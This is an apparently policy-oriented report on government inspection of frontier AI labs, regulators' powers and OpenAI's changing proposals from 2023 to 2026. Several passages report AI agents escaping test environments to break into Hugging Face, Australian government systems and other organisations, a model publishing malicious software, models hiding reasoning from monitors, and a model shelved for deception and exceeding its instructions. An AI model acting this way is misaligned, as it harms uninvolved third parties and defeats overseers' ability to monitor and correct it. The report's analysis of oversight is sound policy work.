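# Government inspection of frontier AI labs and review of models before release

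## What it means to inspect an AI lab and to review a model before release

To find out what advanced AI can do, governments can test new models before the public gets them and inspect the companies that build them. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write, program and operate a computer across a wide range of subjects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that build these models, called frontier labs, know a great deal about them that outsiders do not. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for government auditors inside the labs. Whether officials should have a right to be there is still disputed.

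### From training to release

A frontier model takes months to make, and what an outsider could learn changes along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for policymakers, divides the process into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, many of them from the internet. During the next stage, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model works through billions or trillions of those examples. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights are what the company gets for that money. Anyone with a copy of them, including a thief, can run the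 model and alter it.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training the developer refines it, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternates between training and testing until the results are satisfactory. Engineers then build a product around the model by adding features such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests.

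The company can now use the model, and its own staff may be the first users. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and argue that it carries its own risks. Customers get a model with training and filters against misuse, but employees often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. An internal model may also have permissions that no public chatbot gets, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs for other models. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, that AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Their account relies heavily on what companies have chosen to disclose, so it cannot establish how common the riskiest arrangements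 are. They see this lack of information as part of the problem, because officials know about a purely internal model only what its owner tells them, whereas a product on sale attracts complaints, press coverage and the attention of rivals.

In a hypothetical case, a lab starts a training run in January, gives the resulting model to its own researchers in April and puts it on sale in August. In January there is no model worth testing, but an outsider could read the training plan and see how many chips the company has set aside for it. By April the model is ready for tests, and an outsider could also ask who is using it and which of the company's systems it can reach. A reviewer who arrives in July can test something close to the finished product, with its filters on and off. That review comes before the public can use the model, but it is three months late for anyone worried about what the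 model does inside the company. From August anyone with an account can look for faults.

Models also need review after release, because developers keep updating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding accurate on the day of an assessment may mislead within days or weeks. How much a later review can achieve depends on how the company releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still correct or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies, so the review before release is the last one that can prevent harm.

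### Testing a model and inspecting a company

Reviewing a model and inspecting a lab are different jobs, though people who debate the subject often treat them as one. A government can test a model from its own offices without meeting anyone who built it. To inspect a lab, officials have to examine its premises, records, systems and staff.

The basic tool for testing a model is the evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might set the model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes. How much an evaluation reveals depends on the tester's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds. With black-box access, the tester can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's weights and inner workings, so the tester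 can mount stronger attacks or train the model further to see what it does once its refusals are gone. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's methods, code, data and internal test results, which help the tester decide where to probe. This material concerns the company as much as the model, so a tester who asks for it is already partly inspecting the company.

Pre-release review is any examination of a model by outsiders before the public can use it. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But even a good test leaves many questions unanswered. Officials who find that a model is poor at hacking, for example, still do not know whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights from the company's servers, whether customers will receive the version that was tested, or whether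 employees are already using a stronger model.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation by examining one component in isolation. They argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and company governance interact, and that even a model that is never released can cause harm. They point to commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Testing the model would not reveal that pressure, but interviews and internal records might.

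Officials who inspect a lab may find tight security and conscientious staff but learn nothing about whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A government that wants to know about both the lab's practices and the model's capabilities has to inspect the lab and review the model.

An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, much as an accountant checks a firm's books. Unlike an inspector, who is an official, an auditor may well be a private body. The work can be similar, though. The auditors Brundage and colleagues describe would interview staff, read governance records and see how the company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but they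 concede that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

Licensing is a rule that a company may not train or release a model until an authority approves, whereas evaluation, audit and inspection are ways of finding things out. A licensing authority would need at least one of them to base its decision on.

### The public bodies involved

Three public bodies test or supervise frontier models in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

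The American testing body is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until some point in 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

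Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, in cooperation with their developers, and had tested more than 30 by December 2025.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* (EU AI Office) employs more than 125 people. It has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has had formal powers to investigate and penalise developers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes these powers as significant.

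### A scale of government powers

What any such body can find out depends on the powers behind it. The table sets these out from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the government learns or can do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | It can test the models that a company chooses to show it, on terms the company accepts. |
| Duty to report | It learns what the company writes about its own models, practices and accidents. |
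| Right to demand documents | It can put its own questions and read records that the company would not have volunteered. |
| Right to test | It can check the company's claims against the model itself, even if the company objects. |
| Right to enter | It can see who uses unreleased models, how the company guards the weights and whether daily practice matches the paperwork. |
| Right to forbid release | It can keep a model from the public, whatever the company wants. |

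Voluntary access has little legal force, but it can be extensive. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to see the full range of a model's abilities. A willing company may share more than a reluctant one would under compulsion. But it can also stop cooperating, and the company least willing to take part may be the one whose model most needs testing.

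When the law requires a company to report, the company still writes the reports itself. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires summaries of internal use every quarter and reports of incidents within 15 days; New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for an incident. Kwon and Casper point out that both laws give officials summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, and that neither law provides an independent way to check them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on the specific information companies should give about models in internal use. They propose that companies describe each model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and who is responsible for it.

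A right to demand documents lets officials obtain the data behind a summary, but only if they know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem here, because a regulator cannot request test results for an internal model it has never heard of, and it would need oversight of the company to learn that the model exists. A right to test has the same limit, since officials can only demand to test a model they know about.

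A right to enter partly breaks the circle, since people on the premises can come across things that nobody reported. Kwon and Casper compare it to the oversight of American nuclear plants, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. The comparison helps show what form the power could take, but it is less useful for judging how well the power would work in a software company, where inspectors would need to watch files and permissions and could walk past them without noticing.

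The right to forbid release takes two forms, which put the burden of delay on different parties. Under licensing, the company must wait until the authority approves the release. Under a power to block or withdraw, the company may release the model unless the authority intervenes, so officials have to find a problem and establish grounds for acting on it before release or soon after, though acting after release may be too late if the model's weights can be downloaded.

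A government need not acquire these powers in order. The EU AI Office can have a model taken off the market, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) does not list a right to enter a lab among the Office's powers. An authority in that position depends largely on the company's own account of what happens inside the lab.

The American federal government is at the weak end of the scale. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, developers may offer the government early access to certain models, but officials may not treat the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Senate negotiators have sought a power to block unsafe models, but in September it existed only in a draft bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).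 As of December 2026, review before release is therefore voluntary under federal law.

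## What OpenAI's chief executive asked for in 2023, and what he has said since

Altman asked for government auditors in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. He did so in an interview with the technology journalist Kara Swisher, which New York Magazine published as *Sam Altman on What Makes Him ‘Super Nervous’ About AI* (2023). He and his company have returned to the subject many times since, and their requests have changed, most of all on whether a government should be able to hold a model back.

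### Auditors in the building

Swisher asked what regulation AI needed in America. Altman wanted, immediately, "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing", at a minimum for companies training models above a certain level of capability. He thought the government should be able to see:

- what the company's latest models can do, "released or not"
- its internal audit procedures and the outside audits it uses
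- how it collects its data
- how it red-teams its models, which means having people attack them to find faults
- what it expects to happen next, including its internal road maps
- when it starts a big training run.

Swisher mentioned that the investor Reid Hoffman had suggested a blue-ribbon panel to help officials learn about AI. Altman said he had nothing against panels but that he meant "government auditors sitting in our buildings".

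Most of the list concerns the company rather than any one model, so Altman was asking for inspection as well as testing. His request also covered models that only OpenAI's staff could use. But he did not say whether the auditors could demand documents that the company preferred to withhold, whom they would report to, or what would happen if they found something alarming. He presented access as a first step that could begin at once, while officials worked out what kind of oversight they wanted.

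An exchange about Silicon Valley Bank a few moments earlier shows why the missing powers matter. The bank had just collapsed, and Altman asked what its regulators were doing if they had failed to catch the problem. Swisher answered that they had caught it and given warnings. Altman replied that in that case they could have taken the bank over six months before. Bank regulators had the power to act on the information they had, while Altman's request for AI covered only the information.

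Swisher also asked about Congressman Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency dedicated to AI. Altman warned that the question was far outside his expertise, but suggested that existing regulators oversee the uses of AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical advice. He said companies building systems that could become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as able as people across most kinds of work, would probably need a new global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

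### Audits, licences and an international authority

The interview was one of four occasions in 2023 when Altman or OpenAI proposed some form of outside scrutiny. In a February post on its plans for AGI, OpenAI said it was important that efforts like its own "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". It added that getting an independent review before training began might also be important at some point. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, call a model safe to release or withdraw one from use. Governments would have insight into training runs above a certain scale, a smaller role than the one proposed in the March interview.

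In his written statement to the Senate in May, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Companies would have to test their models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. The statement left open the choice between licensing and registration, which is much weaker because it only tells the government that a model exists. At the hearing he went further and suggested an American or global agency that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as the blogger thezvi reports in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

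Six days after the hearing, Altman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They defined superintelligence as future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They expected that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually have to answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. Tracking chip and electricity use could help it find such projects. Companies could first adopt some of its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

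The same post proposed an exemption that critics and defenders of OpenAI have argued over since. The three wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. They exempted the systems of the day because they thought the risks were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Read literally, this exempted GPT-4, although two months earlier Altman had wanted officials to start looking at his company's work immediately.

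| Proposal in 2023 | Who would look | At what | Could anyone refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, February | Independent auditors; governments for large training runs | New systems before release, later perhaps plans before training | No authority named, though public standards would guide the company |
| Swisher interview, March | Government auditors on the premises | Unreleased models, audits, data, red-teaming, road maps, training runs | He did not ask for this |
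| Senate testimony, May | Company and outside testers, under a government scheme | Models above a capability threshold | Yes under licensing, no under registration alone |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May | An international authority | Systems, safety compliance and security above a threshold | It could restrict deployment |

Altman's four positions were compatible. The auditors could have started work in 2023, whereas the international authority was meant for machines that nobody had yet built. But a government could accept his auditors without gaining any say over releases, or run a licensing office that never sent anyone to a lab. Two years later, Altman dropped his support for licensing.

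### From early access to "disastrous"

In 2024 OpenAI voluntarily accepted government scrutiny, but only of its models, with no officials stationed in its offices. In August Altman announced that the company would give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, early access to its next major model. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute.

Altman's public case for AI policy was meanwhile turning towards competition between countries. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, he presented control of AI as a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). By the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025, a different party controlled the chamber, and senators also saw AI largely as a competition between countries. The Commerce Committee called its hearing "Winning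 the AI Race".

According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025), senators asked how a system of prior government approval would affect America's chances in the AI race, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Press accounts quote only that word and paraphrase the rest, so much of its meaning depends on how the senators put the question. Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, later recalled in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four witnesses agreed it would be disastrous to adopt "that heavy-handed regulatory approach", which could cover much more than approval of new models.

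Even on the narrower version, Altman had abandoned the licensing he proposed in 2023. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes the change as a striking reversal, since a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation at the earlier hearing. He had not necessarily changed his position on auditors, who can do their work without power over a release. But he sounded less enthusiastic about the government's technical role. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses to answer yes or no on whether the country needed NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to support standards, the other three said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

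Altman still wanted some regulation. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, quotes him as wanting "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman also noted that he said little about safety, which he had raised dozens of times in 2023. Thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the room. That is plausible, but it would apply just as well to 2023, when the senators wanted to hear about regulation.

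Later in 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI urged frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. It also said the whole field might need to slow down for study as systems came closer to improving themselves.

### Mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, again called for compulsory oversight and proposed a federal law to require it. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Evaluators would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. They could recommend changes, but their role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

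OpenAI also wanted a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent CAISI from blocking a release by being slow. But it would also give developers a reason to submit models when CAISI was overloaded, though this would matter less if the agency were better funded.

The 2026 proposal covers much of what Altman wanted officials to see in 2023, but it would have independent auditors and private assessors examine it. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their internal controls and governance. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models in internal use, the security of models and the company's internal monitoring. They would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better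 AI systems, and pass their findings to CAISI. The government would therefore learn a lot about what happens inside the labs, mostly at second hand, without needing to station officials there.

The plan offers less when a test goes badly. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by Thezvi, includes the complaint that it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI wanted enforceable penalties for companies that broke their safety obligations, so a reckless release might be punished afterwards. It also argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. But each lab would still decide whether to release its own model, even if the government's testers had advised against it.

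Altman also planned to tell lawmakers in person that developers should not need government approval for new models, according to a Reuters report cited in a digest on goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Yet within a week he was supporting a much greater power at the international level. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when necessary. They did not explain how such an organisation would know whether a lab had slowed down.

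By July, OpenAI had been through a government review. It released its GPT-5.6 models widely only after what it called a green light from the administration. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the discussions, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". In 2025 he had complained about approval, and a voluntary process in which a company waits for a green light is close to approval in practice. Even so, he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

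Altman also praised the next review, of the more powerful Astra model. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he called it a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." He thought close work with the safety institutes in America, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved. He said of his first Senate hearing, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He attributed its inaction to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation.

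On 9 September OpenAI pressed Congress to act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the country needed mandatory national requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026). He did not revive the request for licensing. He expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards, even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to back, and said the jump in AI's capabilities had made the company reconsider.

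On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting across borders. Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he wanted common standards for testing and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. This call for verification was the closest he came in 2026 to the inspecting authority he asked for in 2023. His proposal was also stricter than OpenAI's June proposal, because a lab would have to make its case before training rather than before release.

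In their most recent statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman say they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains how the limits would work. Labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The thresholds could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. It thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

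This goes beyond anything OpenAI proposed in 2023 in one respect, since a lab would have to prove its case again at every step. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In May 2023 both men signed a proposal for an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment, and a perplexity limit would need a similar authority. A lab calculates the score of its own unreleased model, so a rival or a government would have to take that score on trust unless an outsider could run the same test on the same model.

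### Whether the proposal served OpenAI

From the start, critics have suspected that OpenAI wants regulation because it can afford to comply and its rivals cannot. A news post from July 2023, *Sam Altman wants it both ways*, warned that Altman's campaign for regulation could limit who works on large models and leave the technology with a few companies, especially OpenAI. Axios reported the same criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic three years later.

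The suspicion arises because audits and delays could hurt small companies more than large ones. If a yearly audit cost $5 million whatever the size of the company, a lab that had raised tens of billions would barely notice the expense, while a challenger that had raised $100 million would lose a twentieth of its money. A large company can also live off its existing products while it waits for a review, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

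OpenAI's main answer, since 2023, has been to propose exempting smaller developers. Lehane wrote that the rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and not to start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier. He added that safety rules should not become a way of restricting open models. According to Stanciuc, Altman insisted at the UN that standards should not lock in incumbents.

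The exemption is a good answer for companies that never intend to compete at the frontier, but a weaker one for companies that do. In the 2023 interview with New York Magazine, Altman said that the competitors he watched most closely were people like "three smart people in a garage" with a very different theory of how to build AGI. A capability threshold would exempt them while they were experimenting but cover them once their idea worked, which is when they would start to threaten OpenAI. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous their model is. If it could do serious harm, the company's small size would be a poor reason not to test it, and a government could pay part of the cost instead of waiving the test.

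Much of the lobbying by OpenAI and its executives has aimed at weaker rules, which complicates the charge. In June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, *Time* magazine reported that the company had pressed European officials to soften the AI Act and argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer wrote to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, on the grounds that such rules belonged at the federal level. A year later Brockman became one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI.

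OpenAI's lobbying against the California bill suggests less that it wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork, which would have been a reason to welcome the bill, than that it favoured oversight in general and resisted particular laws when they came close to passing. Its proposals lend this second suspicion some support. In 2023 it proposed giving the strongest powers to an international authority that did not exist, and in 2026 it wanted a federal law under which CAISI could not block a model and states could no longer regulate the risks the law covered.

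The company's conduct in 2026 is also partial evidence against that suspicion. OpenAI wanted the federal law to build on safety laws from California, New York and Illinois, and by September it was backing further state bills while Congress delayed. Lehane argued that frontier labs currently write most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce the concentration of power. The argument has merit, but it is strongest for rules that a lab cannot ignore, and OpenAI still wants to make the final decision about releasing its models.

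The same rule can also serve both a company's interest and the public's. Altman told Swisher that he was nervous about "the shortcuts that other companies now seem like they want to take", and that OpenAI had spent many months preparing its models for release. In November 2026 he and Brockman argued for shared limits so that cautious labs would not fall behind, and said that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models. A rule that binds every lab would remove that disadvantage. It would also stop a less careful lab from gaining an advantage by rushing, which is a normal reason to regulate an industry.

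*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's response to OpenAI's June proposal of the same title, says most early commentary asked why OpenAI had written the proposal. The institute instead asked what would make the plan work. That is the better way to judge it, because anyone can read the provisions but nobody outside the company can settle what its executives privately want. The provision most convenient for OpenAI may be the right to release a model when CAISI misses its deadline, and every other frontier lab would have the same right.

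## The arguments for and against giving government this right

People often treat several arguments for letting officials into frontier labs as one. Companies know more about their models than the public does. People outside the company bear much of the harm from a bad release, competition rewards haste, and some damage is permanent. Governments also have secret information relevant to some of the risks. These arguments have different premises and support different powers, so a good reason to give officials more information may not justify letting them stop a release.

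Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In several cases, agents got out of companies' test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

### What companies know, and when they find out

One argument for giving government this right is that a company knows far more about its model than anyone outside does, and has reasons to keep some of that knowledge to itself, such as fear of lawsuits and competition. If so, the public cannot judge the risk it faces, but officials with a right of access could judge it on the public's behalf.

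In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test on models that it had made less likely to refuse requests. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. According to OpenAI (2026), one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during hacking tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems, including a Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) lists the dates.

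| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When outsiders learned of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately, in July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent in Australian government systems | 18 June | OpenAI, in mid-August | 10 September |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July |

The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australia's government waited almost three months to be told of the breach, and that OpenAI apologised for the delay. For much of that time, the companies did not know about the intrusions either. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's news prompted it to search 141,006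 test runs. If an official had asked Anthropic's managers in June whether Claude had broken into anyone's systems, they could have given an honest but incorrect denial.

OpenAI's case is better evidence for inspection, because some of its staff had seen signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call then decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An inspector on the premises might have questioned the decision to continue the test, but might also have accepted the staff's explanation.

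The prospect of outside scrutiny helped at Anthropic. While gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its own search had missed. It also changed its view of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but it later found that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. METR is a private body that Anthropic invited in, so the case supports outside access in general more than a government right to it.

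Many other cases are still unknown to the public. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of troubling behaviour. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone, so it is a poor measure of danger. But it gives some idea of how much material an inspector would have to sort through.

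The incidents also show a limit of testing models without inspecting labs. The Trump administration had approved GPT-5.6 earlier in July, according to Quartz (2026). That decision was not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI had switched off some of the public version's safeguards for its hacking test. But the public could learn nothing from that approval about how securely OpenAI was testing a stronger model.

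### Who bears the harm, and why a careful lab may hurry

A company deciding whether to release a model weighs its own gains and losses. If much of the damage would fall on strangers, it will tend to take more risk than they would accept. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern, since they affected systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and reached a customer of another firm, Modal Labs. A Claude model published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

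Courts can shift some of this cost back to the company. OpenAI also had its own reasons to tighten security, since its agents had read 956 secrets stored in its internal systems. But victims can sue only if they know about the harm and can trace it, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing. A company may also be unable to pay for a very large disaster. Liability can therefore reduce the need for inspection but not remove it.

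Competition can push even a cautious company to hurry, as OpenAI argued in November when it called for shared limits. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, released two more models that month and planned another for October. A fast schedule leaves less time to find and fix problems, though it does not prove that the company cut corners.

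Some people inside the labs think commercial pressure is outweighing safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on accounts of the two companies' internal debates from more than two dozen people. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The models had become hard to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the consequences of a release feared that executives would put profit before safety.

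OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Readers cannot settle the disagreement, because the sources are anonymous and the article does not say how many employees it means by "many". Officials who could interview staff in confidence and compare their accounts with the test results would be much better able to settle it.

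The labs slowed down several times in 2026 despite competition. But competition puts a cautious company at a disadvantage, and a company may be less willing to accept that next year. A common rule would reduce this disadvantage only among labs within the same government's reach. Anthropic itself supports slowing frontier development in a coordinated way that others can verify, which would require someone to inspect the labs.

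### Damage that nobody can undo

Governments usually let companies sell products first and deal with faults later. That works badly when the harm cannot be undone, such as when someone steals a model's weights or uses the model to help kill people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that people often discover what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released. Belfield proposes that governments first require notice of large training runs, then require risk assessments before training, and eventually decide on releases using independent tests. If a model failed, the regulator could require more safeguards or further training.

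The incidents of 2026 suggest that a review just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. The agents broke into real systems during company testing, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one that no customer would ever have used. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for government access during development than for a veto over release.

Almost any capable model might contribute to irreversible harm, so a government that blocked releases on that possibility alone would approve almost none. It also has to consider how likely the harm is and how much the model adds to the risk. Delaying a model for a month achieves little if people can already download one that is just as dangerous.

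### What only governments know

Companies can learn a lot about their models' dangerous abilities without government help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

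OpenAI may not know which of those systems matter most to national defence, or which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal the model. Officials may know both but be unable to tell the company. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, accepts this point in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He wants security agencies to keep testing models and working with labs on the threats that government understands best, but he thinks they are ill-suited to regulating the labs.

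This argument is narrower than the others. It applies to hacking, weapons and espionage, but intelligence files are unlikely to help anyone decide whether a model deceives its users. Even on those three subjects, a government could sometimes brief company employees with security clearances instead of sending in inspectors.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

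Opponents of government inspection can fairly claim this as a success, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and its managers gave up a launch without an official ordering them to. If labs reliably do this, a public inspector would add cost and little benefit.

Supporters can reply that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders know that the model didn't meet the standard but not how strict the standard was. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure and within days of the news from Australia, and a company may be more careful while politicians and reporters are watching. The public hears about a model that safety staff managed to stop, but it may never hear about a release they opposed unsuccessfully.

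The case shows that a lab can restrain itself, which some critics doubted, but one decision made under such scrutiny is weak evidence that labs will do so reliably. It also shows that a system that examines models only when they are about to go on sale would miss any model a lab shelves. Government inspectors at the company could ask who was still using such a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Inspectors could check a statement like that, which the public has no way to do.

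### The cost of waiting

Delay, unskilled officials and capture by large firms are mainly objections to a badly designed system, since a better one would reduce all three. Of these, delay has the most money at stake. Ball argues that a lab recovers much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of waiting leaves the lab less time to recover that cost.

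Suppose a model sells at a good price for 120 days and earns the same amount each day. A 30-day wait leaves 90 days and cuts the income by a quarter. If the model would have earned $2 billion, the wait costs $500 million.

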